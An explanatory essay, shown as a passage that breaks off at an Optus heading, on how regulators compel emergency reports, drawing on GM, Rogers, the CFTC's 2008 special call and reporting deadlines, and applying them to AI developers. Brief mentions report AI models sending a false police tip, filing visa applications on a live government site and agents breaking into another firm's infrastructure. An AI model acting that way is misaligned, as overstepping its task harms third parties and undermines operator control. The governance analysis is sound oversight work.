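# Emergency reporting orders: how regulators compel information during fast-moving failures, and how this could work for AI developers

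## What an emergency reporting order is and why reports fall short

An emergency reporting order is a regulator's demand that a named firm explain a failure while it is happening or soon after. The firm must answer written questions, and usually hand over documents, by a date the regulator sets. Regulators of banks, telephone networks, nuclear plants and car makers have such powers. The firm's reply is a special report, which is a report that a regulator orders from a named firm or group of firms outside the regular filings.

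Regulators need such powers because the firm nearly always knows more than they do. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) treats gathering facts from industry as a strategic game. A firm is often the best source on the risks of its own products and the cost of fixing them, and a government agency can seldom collect the same facts cheaply by itself. After a series of blowouts in Firestone tyres, for instance, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, had to find out how much heat, underinflation, tyre design and vehicle design each contributed. Firms readily share information that flatters them but have good reason to withhold the rest. The paper is about writing regulations, which can take years. When a failure develops within hours, an agency is even less likely to find a second source.

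### Filings, duties, orders and subpoenas

Regulators learn much of what they know without issuing an order. Firms report some of it in periodic filings and some under a standing duty, a rule that requires them to report a defined kind of event whenever it happens. Car makers in the United States, for example, must send NHTSA quarterly reports on their recalls and notify it within five working days of deciding that a defect affects safety. Both rules appear in NHTSA's *Consent Order* with General Motors (GM), which settled a dispute over late reporting in 2014.

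The regulator initiates a special report and can use it to ask about an event that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. The Financial Stability Board's *Recommendations to Achieve Greater Convergence in Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023), written for the national authorities that supervise banks and markets, similarly distinguishes between periodic, institution-initiated and authority-initiated reports. The Board advises authorities to collect information ad hoc when they have heard little about a severe incident, when an incident at one institution could recur at others, or when they learn of a possible weakness from the press.

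A court subpoena gathers evidence for a lawsuit. The U.S. Supreme Court explained why a regulator's demand for information can go further in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition and consumer protection agency, had ordered a group of salt producers to stop certain pricing practices, and the producers had reported that they complied. Some four years later, in 1947, the FTC gave them thirty days to file new and much more detailed reports, though it had no evidence of a violation. Two companies refused and called the demand a fishing expedition. Justice Jackson assumed for the sake of argument that it was one, and upheld it anyway. He reasoned that courts decide disputes between parties, so they hesitate to summon evidence before someone shows that it matters to a case. An agency that enforces a law, however, may investigate on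 mere suspicion, or to make sure that nobody is breaking the law. Jackson accepted that the firms best able to supply the facts have the strongest reason to withhold them. The inquiry must still fall within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant.

Agencies also issue their own subpoenas, so the terms overlap. The FTC (2025) explains that its subpoenas can require existing documents and oral testimony. Its civil investigative demands (CIDs), which resemble subpoenas, can also require written reports and answers to questions. Special reports under section 6(b) of the FTC Act consist of such reports and answers, and the FTC may order them even for a general study with no enforcement purpose. Written answers matter in an emergency because the regulator can make the firm count, explain and estimate things that nobody had written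 down. But the 6(b) procedure is slow, because a firm that ignores an order first receives a notice of default, and daily penalties begin only thirty days later.

### One order from start to finish

An order typically moves from a trigger to a demand, a first answer, follow-up questions, supplements (later filings that add to or correct an earlier report), verification and, if the firm has fallen short, a penalty. GM's 2014 ignition switch case unfolded more slowly than a bank run or a network outage, but it is unusually well documented.

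On 7 February 2014 GM told NHTSA that the ignition switch in 619,122 cars could slip out of the "run" position, which cut the power and could stop the airbags from deploying. On 25 February it added another 748,024 vehicles. A chronology that GM had filed the day before prompted the order. After reading the chronology, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the company had reported the defect in time.

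NHTSA issued its *Special Order Directed to General Motors LLC* (2014) on 4 March, with a deadline of 3 April. It asked for engineering drawings, an account of how the switch disabled the airbags, and separate counts of complaints, field reports, crashes and lawsuits for each model and year. GM had to answer every request or explain why it didn't, and give estimates where it lacked precise facts. A responsible officer had to swear that they had directed a diligent search and that the answers were complete and correct. An incomplete or untruthful answer could cost $7,000 a day, up to $35 million, and anyone who falsified or withheld information risked up to 15 years in prison.

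GM said it had addressed nearly 65% of the 107 questions by the deadline, according to Fox Business' *NHTSA Fines GM for Late Response to Questions*. The article adds that NHTSA usually gives car makers more time as long as documents keep coming, but this time it did not. GM explained, a day late, that it was waiting for an internal investigation by Anton Valukas, a former US attorney. NHTSA's chief counsel, Kevin Vincent, replied that this investigation was "irrelevant to GM's legal obligation" (Fortune, 2014). GM pointed to the nearly 21,000 documents it had produced and said it had cooperated fully, but Vincent was concerned with the questions still open. He said a response is complete when the company "fully and substantively answers all questions and produces all responsive documents" (Autoblog, 2014).

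NHTSA followed up at once with a second special order on 4 April, about GM's tests of a stopgap in which drivers took everything except the car key off the key ring. The question was urgent because people were still driving the cars. GM's remaining answers took much longer. In the May settlement, NHTSA listed twelve requests that GM still had to answer in full, and it allowed another 90 days for the remaining complaints and field reports. The last records to arrive were the ones an outsider could have used to count the incidents.

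To verify GM's answers, NHTSA relied heavily on people GM had chosen. It had the officer's oath, and it required a full copy of Valukas's report by the end of June. It also put GM under three years of supervision and, for the first year, required a monthly list of every safety issue under review. GM paid $35 million, the legal maximum, for breaking the standing duty to report within five working days. For its late answer to the special order, it paid $7,000 a day until it handed over the Valukas report. Good Jobs First, which keeps a database of corporate penalties, puts that total at $441,000, which amounts to 63 days of delay and is about an eightieth of the $35 million penalty.

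### Three reasons why information is missing

For regulators' purposes, a report is complete if it contains everything the order asked for that the firm knew or could reasonably have found out. Reports fall short of this standard for different reasons.

A report has a detection gap when it leaves out something the firm itself does not know. For example, a model made by the AI company Anthropic sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and Anthropic did not detect it until late September (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

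A disclosure gap is information that a firm has but has not disclosed. For example, GM admitted knowing about its ignition switch problem for more than ten years, and officials linked the switch to 13 deaths (Barajas, 2014, *GM fined $35 million for ignition switch defects*).

A definition gap is information that goes unreported because the event falls outside the wording of the reporting duty or the question asked. Another Anthropic model, told to fill in a practice form, filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Nobody had hacked anything, so a reporting duty limited to cyber intrusions would probably not have covered the incident.

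A remedy for one of these gaps does little for the others. Fines cannot make a firm report what it has not noticed, though they can punish it for not looking. Closing a detection gap requires better monitoring, with logs, alarms and people to read them. If the firm already knows about the problem, more monitoring only gives it more information to withhold, and the regulator has to make withholding worse for the firm than reporting. The Financial Stability Board lists fear of reputational damage and of closer scrutiny among the causes of late reports, and a regulator can accidentally increase that fear by treating every early report as an admission of wrongdoing. If the rule is badly worded, the firm may be monitoring closely and complying exactly, and only a better rule will help. US agencies tried to provide clearer wording in October 2026 with voluntary guidance that, Hoefer reports, defined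 a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. Better wording is hard to achieve because a long list of criteria makes reporting harder, while a vague one leads to missing, late or unnecessary reports.

Gaps in reports look alike from outside, whatever their cause. GM's recall grew from 619,122 vehicles to 2,190,934 in seven weeks, and a regulator could not tell from the figures alone whether GM was still tracing parts or was slow to admit what it had traced. A large firm may also "know" something only in the sense that one engineer knows it and has not passed it on. Perhaps for this reason, the 2014 settlement addressed all the causes together. Besides fining GM, NHTSA required it to improve its analysis of complaint and warranty data, which helps with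 detecting defects, and to maintain a channel for employees to raise safety concerns without retaliation. The settlement also dealt with a loophole in the definition of when the duty to report begins. The five-day clock starts when a company determines that a defect affects safety, so a company could delay its report by delaying the meeting to decide this. The settlement barred GM from delaying such meetings on the ground that it had not yet found the precise cause or a remedy.

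### Speed against completeness

Even a firm that monitors its systems well, hides nothing and is asked a clear question cannot report fully on the first day. The Financial Stability Board notes that the cause and extent of a cyber incident may stay unknown for some time, and that the staff who could find out are also the ones trying to stop it. In its example, a large international bank has to report one incident in every jurisdiction where it operates. In the first 72 hours, the bank must phone five or more authorities, write 7 to 13 reports, complete 12 to 14 forms and enter details in 5 to 9 online portals. Early reports are therefore uncertain, and the regulator has to decide what to do before a complete one arrives.

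It can go wrong in two ways. It can act on an overstated report, or it can wait on an understated one.

The outage at Rogers, a Canadian telephone and internet company, shows how a company can come to understate a failure. The network failed on 8 July 2022, cutting off access to the 9-1-1 emergency line. On 9 July Rogers announced on its website that it had restored services and that its systems were close to fully operational. Two days later many customers were still reporting interruptions, according to *Commission Letter adressed to Ted Woodhead (Rogers Communications Canada Inc.)* (2022), which the CRTC, Canada's telecommunications regulator, sent on 12 July. The CRTC gave Rogers ten days to answer several dozen questions. It asked what information the company had used to confirm the 9 July message and whether that information was reliable. It also asked how far the outage had hampered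 Rogers' own staff in finding the cause, since a network failure can cut off the engineers who have to diagnose it.

A full account took far longer. On 5 August the CRTC asked Rogers 18 more questions with 44 parts, which Rogers (2022) answered on 22 August. The regulator also obtained an outside assessment from the consultancy Xona Partners, which is a stronger check than a company's own sworn answers. Xona found that Rogers had dealt with the cause of the outage. The CRTC published a summary of the assessment on 4 July 2024, almost two years after the network went down (*Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball (Rogers Communications Canada Inc.)*, 2024). Findings that late can guide later repairs, but they came too late to help anyone trying to call an ambulance during the outage.

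There is less evidence of overstated reports, but a system that rewards early warning has to expect some. The Financial Stability Board wants firms to report an incident when it will probably cross the threshold, and to "downgrade" it later if it turns out smaller. In the meantime, the authority may speak to the public during a widespread incident to maintain confidence in the financial system. A statement based on an overstated report could weaken that confidence.

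Which error is worse depends largely on how easily the regulator can undo its action. One of the CRTC's complaints was that Rogers had not told Canadians about other ways to reach 9-1-1. Such a notice does little harm if the outage ends an hour later, so a rough early report is enough to justify it. Closing a bank or recalling two million cars requires stronger evidence. A regulator can also write the order to get usable information early. NHTSA told GM to estimate where it lacked precise facts and to give, for each answer, the source and the date on which it last gathered the information. An official can act on a dated estimate and revise the decision when a supplement arrives.

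### Why the question now reaches AI developers

Companies that build advanced AI systems now hold facts about fast-moving failures that officials cannot easily get elsewhere, but American law requires them to disclose few of these facts. On 16 September 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the infrastructure of the AI startup Hugging Face, CNA published an explainer that found no broad federal requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Existing rules cover particular consequences, such as a cybersecurity incident that matters to investors or a leak of personal data. Because of this definition gap, a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it if none of these consequences has followed.

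PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a 25 June proposal to make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. In October, a White House task force declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but Hoefer notes that the practices federal agencies published that month are voluntary. Without a general standing duty to report, federal officials learn mostly what developers have noticed and chosen to tell them, unless an agency already has the power to order a report.

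## The legal powers to demand a report at short notice

A regulator can order a report only if a law allows it to. Legislatures usually grant this power in broad terms, years before anyone needs it. They decide which firms have to answer and for what purpose, but leave the questions and the deadline to the regulator because they cannot draft questions about a failure that has not happened yet.

### Standing powers in the United States, Britain and the European Union

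Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act is among the broadest of these powers. The FTC can require "annual or special" reports, or written answers to specific questions, about a company's organization, business, conduct, practices and management, and about its relations with other companies and people. It chooses the form, can require an oath, and sets a "reasonable period" for filing, which it may extend. The power covers most industries, though banks and common carriers are largely exempt. The FTC has sent such orders to AI companies.

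A banking supervisor can demand a narrower report, and do so more discreetly. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* allows the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, to call for special reports from any one of them "whenever in his judgment the same are necessary" for his supervisory duties. The report need contain only what he specifies, and the bank publishes it only if he tells it to. He can therefore put a single question to a weak bank without alarming its depositors. He can also call for extra reports on a bank's affiliates when he needs them to understand the bank. For regular statements of condition, Congress once gave national banks five days, extended this to ten in 1959, and since 1989 has let the Comptroller set the deadline.

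The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, can require a plant operator to submit written statements under oath at any time under rule 50.54(f). The NRC uses these statements to decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the plant's licence, so the operator knows that a poor answer could close the plant. The agency must justify the burden of its questions by their possible importance for safety, unless it is only checking that the plant complies with its existing licence terms. These rules may change. A presidential order of May 2025 required the agency to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, and the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* refers repeatedly to Part 50, which contains this rule.

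The law behind NHTSA's special orders, such as those it sent GM in 2014, lets the agency demand reports or sworn answers from any person "by general or special order". A general order can go to a whole class of companies. Since 2021 NHTSA has used a general order to make companies with automated driving systems report certain crashes, creating a standing duty without writing a new regulation.

Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act gives financial regulators two powers. Under section 165, they can require an authorised firm to hand over specified information or documents that they reasonably need for their work. The firm must comply by a reasonable deadline, or without delay if an officer with written authority asks in person. Under section 166, they can require a report from a "skilled person", typically an accountant, lawyer or consultant, whom the regulator appoints or approves and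 the firm pays. Section 166 therefore avoids much of the problem NHTSA faced when it had to rely on an investigator GM had picked. But an outsider needs time to learn how the firm works, so a regulator in a hurry would normally start with section 165.

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, can seek information from a company by simple request or by decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but if it answers, the Commission can fine it for incorrect or misleading information. A decision obliges the company to answer, and the Commission can then also fine it for an incomplete or late reply. The company can challenge the decision in court. A simple request is easier to issue and may be enough for a company that wants to cooperate, but it only delays the binding demand if the company is unwilling.

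### What *Morton Salt* allows and what it leaves open

Broad wording like this lets an agency demand information before it has evidence of a violation. As the previous section described, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that kind of demand in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). Justice Jackson compared the agency to a grand jury, which can start gathering evidence without a pending case. He concluded that the FTC did not have to trust the salt producers to keep obeying its earlier order until evidence of a violation turned up by chance.

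The salt companies' narrower arguments also failed. They pointed out that the FTC had never used section 6 to check compliance with an order, and Jackson replied that an agency does not lose a power by leaving it unused. They argued that Congress had meant section 6 for general economic surveys, but the Court found nothing to stop the FTC from using the information for any of its duties, including enforcement. A firm answering an urgent question about safety therefore has to expect its answer to be used in a case against it.

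The companies also invoked the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The U.S. Supreme Court had already upheld demands for corporate records in *Oklahoma Press v. Walling*, a case about wage inspectors' subpoenas, and Jackson built on that decision. He wrote that corporations "can claim no equality with individuals" in the right to privacy, since the government grants them privileges such as access to interstate commerce and may attach regulation to those privileges. He considered even "official curiosity" a sufficient reason to demand information.

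The Court's requirements of authority, relevance and definiteness set only loose limits. One company warned that the FTC might next order car makers to file reports that included actual cars. Jackson said the agency would have to stop well short of this, but declined to say where. He also expected a firm to ask the agency for reasonable terms before going to court. Neither salt company had done so. Both had denied that the FTC could issue any such order, reasonable or not, so they had no evidence of what compliance would cost.

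A firm that thinks an order is unlawful may have to refuse it and wait for the government to sue while daily penalties pile up. Jackson wrote that courts might be able to step in if an agency let penalties accumulate while avoiding a court test of the order, but he did not have to decide how in that case.

For emergencies, the delay in the case matters as much as the doctrine. The FTC issued its order, with the thirty-day deadline, on 2 September 1947. Most of the dispute was about whether the agency could demand the report at all, and both lower courts said no. The Supreme Court reversed them on 6 February 1950, 29 months after the order. American agencies usually have to ask a court to enforce their demands, so a firm that is willing to litigate can hold out for longer than most emergencies last. The ruling shortened later disputes by settling the main question, and firms now mostly argue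 about scope.

### What slows or narrows a demand

The Paperwork Reduction Act can delay a US federal agency that wants to put identical questions to ten or more persons. The agency must first publish its plan for 60 days of public comment. It must then send the questions to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, which has up to 60 days to decide whether to approve them. If the agency skips this process, it cannot penalise anyone for failing to answer.

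The Act exempts investigations of specific people or companies, so NHTSA did not need clearance to question GM. It also exempts the FTC's CIDs. An inquiry into a whole industry gets no such exemption, even though a regulator may need one badly when a failure at one firm could recur at others. There are some ways around the delay:

- OMB can approve questions quickly, for up to 180 days, if the agency needs the answers for its mission and the normal procedure would probably lead to public harm, or if something unforeseen has happened.
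- An agency can clear a set of questions before it needs them, since an ordinary approval lasts up to three years.
- It can ask fewer than ten firms. In 2020, for example, the FTC sent 6(b) orders to nine social media and video companies. OMB's rules presume, however, that questions to all or most of an industry reach ten or more persons.

Firms that receive an order can object that the questions are irrelevant or too burdensome. These objections rarely defeat an order outright, but they can delay it. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a demand is too burdensome only if complying threatens to unduly disrupt or seriously hinder a business's normal operations. According to a Lumen Learning business law textbook, conglomerates in the 1970s had combined so many kinds of business that the FTC's figures on company performance became useless for studying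 separate industries. The agency ordered dozens of large companies to break their figures down by line of business. Many of them sued, and the appeals court did not uphold the orders until 1978. A regulator that asks for figures a company has never compiled should expect objections about burden more often than one that asks for existing records.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers, but not the underlying facts, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). A car maker may be able to withhold its lawyer's memo about a faulty switch, but it still has to say that the switch fails. Companies often put lawyers in charge of investigating a serious incident, so much of what they learn is recorded in documents they can try to withhold. Written questions are therefore a better way to get the facts than demands for documents.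 Privilege is narrower in EU competition law, where it does not cover a company's communications with its in-house lawyers.

The privilege against self-incrimination gives American companies almost no protection. Jackson noted in *Morton Salt* that corporations have no constitutional immunity from self-incrimination, whereas an individual can refuse to answer or demand immunity from prosecution before answering. An engineer may therefore stay silent about something that the company has to report.

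European companies have a little more protection. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a French chemicals company challenged an order to answer the European Commission's questions about a suspected price-fixing cartel. The European Court of Justice held that the Commission could make the company state facts and hand over documents, even if these helped to prove the case against it. But the Commission could not demand answers that would amount to an admission, because it has to prove the infringement itself. The Court upheld questions about the producers' meetings and who had attended them, and annulled those that would have made Orkem admit to taking part in price fixing. Most emergency questions are allowed under this rule, because they ask what failed, when, and how many people it affected. Asking why a company broke its duty to report earlier is closer to demanding an admission, and a regulator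 can leave that question for later.

Trade secret protection mainly restricts what a regulator may do with a company's answer, and seldom excuses the company from answering. The FTC Act bars the agency from publishing trade secrets, and federal officials who leak them can face criminal charges. These rules make disclosure safer for the company, but they prevent outsiders from checking the agency's conclusions.

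### An industry-wide demand: the CFTC's special call of 2008

In the first half of 2008 the price of oil rose from $96 to $140 a barrel, and many people blamed financial investors. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) could not check this with its usual data. It regulates American markets in futures, which are standard, exchange-traded contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Pension funds and other large investors were putting money into commodity indexes, which track the prices of a basket of goods. The larger ones typically used swaps, which are private contracts with a dealer, often one owned by a bank. The dealer then covered its remaining risk with futures. The CFTC could see the dealer's futures but did not routinely see the clients behind them.

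The CFTC did have a broader rule, regulation 18.05. It requires a trader whose futures positions are large enough to be reportable to keep records of its related dealings, including those off the exchange, and to provide any pertinent information on request. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on Commodity Swap Dealers & Index Traders with Commission Recommendations* (2008), the agency had previously sent these requests, known as "special calls", to one or a few traders at a time, when it suspected manipulation in a particular market. In June 2008 it used the same power to survey a large part of the industry.

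The CFTC's staff sent 43 requests to 32 firms and their subsidiaries. Sixteen requests went to swap dealers with a large index business, 13 to other swap dealers with large futures positions, and 14 to index funds. The firms had to supply figures for the end of each month from December 2007 to June 2008, and then keep reporting within five business days of every month's end. In each request, the staff warned that a knowingly false or materially incomplete answer was a crime. For two firms with a foreign parent, the CFTC got help from the regulator in the parent's country.

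The staff wrote the questions without knowing what they would find. They asked for the total value of each firm's index business, by commodity and type of client. They also asked dealers to estimate how many futures contracts they would have held if they had covered every client's position on an exchange. Dealers offset many of these positions against one another, so their actual futures holdings would have understated what clients were buying. Firms also had to name their largest clients. The staff deliberately set a low threshold of $100 million for index fund clients because they preferred too much data to too little. They told dealers to group clients under common ownership "as best you know" and invited them to explain how they reached their answers.

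All the firms complied. About 35 staff members spent nearly 4,000 hours on the call over 14 weeks, and the CFTC (2008) published the results on 11 September. Index investment had grown from $146 billion at the end of December to $200 billion at the end of June, of which $161 billion was in commodities traded on American exchanges. The oil figures were the most striking:

| | 31 December 2007 | 31 March 2008 | 30 June 2008 |
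|---|---|---|---|
| Value of index investment in crude oil | $39 billion | $41 billion | $51 billion |
| Equivalent number of futures contracts | 408,000 | 398,000 | 363,000 |
| Oil price per barrel | $96 | $102 | $140 |

The value of these investments rose by about 30% while the number of contracts fell by 11%. The staff concluded that the value had risen because the oil price had, and that new money was not flowing in. A regulator that had asked only for dollar values would probably have concluded that new money was flowing in.

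The staff also compared clients' combined holdings with the limits and review thresholds that apply on exchanges. Of about 550 large clients the firms had named, 18 investors with no commercial use for the commodity would have exceeded a limit or threshold if all their holdings had been on an exchange. None had broken a rule, because the limits did not cover swaps. The published report identified them only by descriptions such as "a U.S. hedge fund" or "a European pension fund".

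The staff acknowledged the data's weaknesses. The survey could not measure how much trading was speculative, because it classified traders by type of firm, and one firm may both hedge and speculate. It covered only traders with reportable futures positions, although the staff thought this left out little. In crude oil, the dealers that answered held at least 90% of all swap dealers' futures and options positions. A larger problem was that the questions did not match how firms kept their records. Some firms filed parts of their data several times, as late as the first week of September, and the staff had to redo their calculations. To meet a 15 September deadline to report to Congress, they analysed three dates instead of seven and concentrated on four markets.

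Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, dissented from the recommendations accompanying the report. He praised the staff but doubted that they had received enough reliable data, and he objected to drawing conclusions about what had moved oil prices. His caution about prices seems justified. The figures are good evidence that index investors as a group held fewer oil contracts in June than in December, but month-end totals cannot show what these investors did on the days when prices jumped, or whether their presence affected other traders. Chilton also wanted Congress to give the CFTC explicit authority to collect data on private swaps. The agency had obtained its information through a rule for futures traders, which would not have covered a dealer without large futures positions.

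The demand had lasting effects on routine reporting. In 2009 the CFTC began publishing a version of its weekly market report that separated swap dealers from commercial firms such as producers, a change it attributed to the 2008 findings. In March of that year, it also issued a notice opening a review of the dealers' exemption from limits on futures positions. The special call became a monthly filing, from which the CFTC published selected quarterly figures four to five weeks after the date they described. If a firm later corrected its data, the agency generally did not revise the published figures unless the change was extraordinary.

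## Questions, deadlines and staged reports

The firms that answered the CFTC's special call were not in trouble and had weeks to compile their figures. A firm whose network or payment system has just failed has little time and few facts, so under most reporting rules it provides information in stages. It first sends a short notice that something has gone wrong, then sends updates as it learns more, and submits a final report on the cause some weeks later.

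Lawmakers who write a standing duty have to decide in advance when each stage is due. A regulator writing a special order has only a day or two to make the same decisions.

### What starts the clock

A rule that sets a 24-hour deadline also needs to specify when the 24 hours start. The earliest option is the event itself. American reactor operators must telephone the NRC within four or eight hours of certain events, such as an automatic emergency shutdown. This suits a control room, where operators normally see the event as it happens. At a firm with poor monitoring, the deadline could pass before anyone knew about the event.

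Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, the reporting deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of a leak or loss of personal data. European data protection authorities consider a company aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised such data, and they allow a short investigation first. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a 2022 American law whose detailed rule is still unfinished, uses a slightly different test. According to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), a company would have to report within 72 hours after it "reasonably believes" a serious cyber incident has occurred. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is writing the rule, expected companies to form that belief within hours, not days. The wording also allows an investigator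 to ask later whether the company already had enough evidence to form it.

Under other rules, the deadline runs from a decision by the firm. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at financial firms, sets a deadline that runs from when the firm classifies an incident as major. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets one that runs from when a listed company determines that a cyber incident is material, meaning important to investors. A decision is easy to date, and waiting for one spares the regulator many trivial reports. But a firm can postpone its deadline by postponing the decision, as GM could by delaying a meeting. DORA limits this with a second deadline that runs from when the firm becomes aware of the incident, and the SEC requires companies to decide "without unreasonable delay".

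### What to ask for at each stage

Some rules require very little information in a first notice. American banks may phone or email their supervisor, and the rule prescribes no form or content. Under NIS2, an EU directive on the cybersecurity of important services such as energy and telecommunications, a firm's early warning must state whether the firm suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The GDPR requires more, including the approximate number of people affected, the likely consequences and the company's response. If the company cannot supply all of this information at once, it may provide it in phases.

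On the first day, a regulator could reasonably use a special order to ask what has stopped working, where, since when, who could be hurt, and what the firm is doing about it. If the firm gives a number, it should also explain how it got the number and whether it expects the number to rise. Otherwise an official can easily assume that the first few cases staff happened to find are the total.

Updates can follow a timetable or depend on events. Reactor operators must immediately report any further deterioration, and keep a telephone line to the NRC open if the agency asks. DORA sets a date for an intermediate report and also requires an update once normal business resumes. With a timetable, a missed update alerts the regulator. If updates are due only when there is news, a regulator who hears nothing cannot tell whether nothing has happened or the company has failed to report.

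The cause usually belongs in the final report, because a firm that commits to one too early may later be reluctant to abandon it. The NRC's written event reports, due within 60 days, must describe the sequence of events, the cause, the safety consequences, the planned corrections and any similar earlier events.

### Contacts, signatures and records

Someone must be available to read the notice when it arrives. The NRC staffs an operations centre around the clock, and a company that reports under the GDPR must name a contact who can provide more information. A special order should give an official's name and telephone number, and require the firm to name someone with the authority to answer. It should also ask for a deputy, because the best-informed person may be asleep or busy with the repair.

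Sworn statements suit final reports better than first notices. An officer who has to swear that an answer is complete will want lawyers to check every figure, which would make a first notice too slow. The NRC accepts event notifications by telephone, though it can demand sworn statements later under rule 50.54(f). For early answers, a regulator could ask an officer to certify less, for example that the figures were the best available at a stated hour and that the firm will correct them.

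Records need protection from the start because many computer systems overwrite their logs after a few days or weeks, and engineers who rebuild a failed server may erase the evidence of why it failed. A preservation order requires a firm to stop routine deletion and keep specified records. The regulator can send it before deciding what questions to ask. Under American law, for instance, a government body can require a communications or cloud provider to preserve records for 90 days while it seeks a court order or other legal process, and can renew the request for another 90 days.

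CISA's proposed rule would automatically require companies to keep logs, forensic evidence and other records of a reported incident for at least two years after their latest report. CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Companies would not have to create records they did not already have, so the duty to preserve would do little about those that log too little.

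### The main deadlines compared

The table compares seven sets of rules. The nuclear deadlines are those in force before the NRC's rewrite of its regulations.

| Rule | What starts the clock | First notice | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA (EU financial firms) | Classifying an incident as major | 4 hours, and normally within 24 hours of awareness | Intermediate report 72 hours after the first notice; final report a month after the latest intermediate report |
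| NIS2 (important services in the EU) | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours | Fuller notice within 72 hours of awareness; final report a month after that notice |
| GDPR (personal data in the EU) | Awareness of a breach | 72 hours | Missing information in phases, with no fixed date |
| US bank rule | Determining that a serious computer incident has occurred | 36 hours | None under this rule |
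| 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73 (US reactors) | Declaring an emergency, or the occurrence of another listed event | 1 hour for an emergency; 4 or 8 hours for most other events | Written report within 60 days of discovery |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 (listed companies) | Determining that a cyber incident is material | 4 business days, in public | Amendment within 4 business days of obtaining information that was missing |
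| CIRCIA (proposed) | Reasonable belief that a covered incident has occurred; paying a ransom | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom | Supplements when substantial new information appears |

The SEC filing differs from the others because it informs investors, which means the attacker can read it too. The company can leave out technical details that would hamper its response. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for breaches that pose a high risk to people.

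CIRCIA's deadlines do not bind anyone yet. CISA proposed its rule in April 2024, missed its September 2026 target for publishing the final version, and sent it to the White House for review on 1 October. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 10 November that the review was still going on. The National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* points out that, under the new rule, listed companies would still have to file with the SEC, and defence contractors with security clearance would still have 72 hours to report cyber incidents to the Department of War.

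An invented example shows how much the choice of trigger matters. Suppose a banking group has one subsidiary in Germany and another in the United States, and a faulty software update stops payments at both. DORA and the US bank rule both cover accidents as well as attacks. In German time, the deadlines would run as follows:

- **Monday, 02:00.** Payments start to fail, but nobody notices. No clock is running.
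- **Monday, 06:00.** Staff in both countries see the failures. DORA's 24-hour limit starts in Germany. The American clock does not, because the bank has not yet determined how serious the incident is.
- **Monday, 10:00.** The German bank classifies the incident as major, so its first notice is due at 14:00.
- **Monday, 13:00.** The American bank determines that the failure has materially disrupted service to a large share of its customers. It now has 36 hours.
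- **Monday, 14:00.** The German bank sends its first notice.
- **Wednesday, 01:00.** The American bank's notice is due. It owes nothing further under this rule, although its supervisor can ask questions.
- **Thursday, 14:00.** The German bank's intermediate report is due, and its final report a month after it files that.

The German supervisor hears about the failure 12 hours after it began, while the American one may have to wait 47 hours. If the American managers had taken another day to decide, the wait could have been 71 hours. The German bank had to give notice by 06:00 on Tuesday at the latest, unless it took more than a day to recognise the incident as major. It would then have had four hours from the time it did so.

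### Rogers, July 2022

Four days after Rogers's network failed, the CRTC sent the company a thorough set of questions, but the order made little use of stages. It listed 54 items under four headings: the outage itself, its effect on emergency services, earlier outages, and compensation. The CRTC worded many of them carefully, asking for the number of affected customers by province and provider, and by type of customer "where possible", and for the number of failed 9-1-1 calls by province. It asked about earlier outages only if they had happened since the start of 2019, lasted at least four hours and affected 100,000 or more subscribers at their peak.

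All 54 items were due on the same day, however, so Rogers had as long to report when 9-1-1 access had returned as it had to explain its refunds. The CRTC could have asked for the emergency facts within a day or two and left the history of earlier outages until August.

The public learned less than the regulator did. The CRTC wanted as much as possible on the public record, and told Rogers to file an abridged version of any answer that Rogers considered confidential. On 22 July Rogers filed full answers, an abridged version and six entirely confidential appendices, according to a later letter from CRTC staff. The CRTC said on 5 August that the full reply had helped it understand the outage's cause and impact. It sent its follow-up questions in confidence, and Rogers said that even the questions contained sensitive information, such as the names of its equipment suppliers. The Wire Report's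 *Rogers answers CRTC request for information on July outage* (2022) described the public version of the second reply as "heavily redacted".

Arguments over confidentiality lasted much longer than the outage. In July 2024, CRTC staff were still asking Rogers for a public version of its letter explaining why parts of the Xona assessment should stay secret. To inform the public quickly, a regulator could ask for a short public summary along with the full answers. The summary would be easier to read than a redacted document.

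Before Rogers had answered, a minister had directed the major telephone companies to agree on emergency roaming, how to help one another during outages, and how to inform the public. Scott (2022) welcomed the direction in *Statement by Ian Scott, Chairperson and CEO of the CRTC*. In 2023 the CRTC created a standing duty for carriers to notify it within two hours of learning of a major outage and to file a detailed report within 14 days, so it would no longer need a special order to get the basic facts.

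### Optus, September 2025

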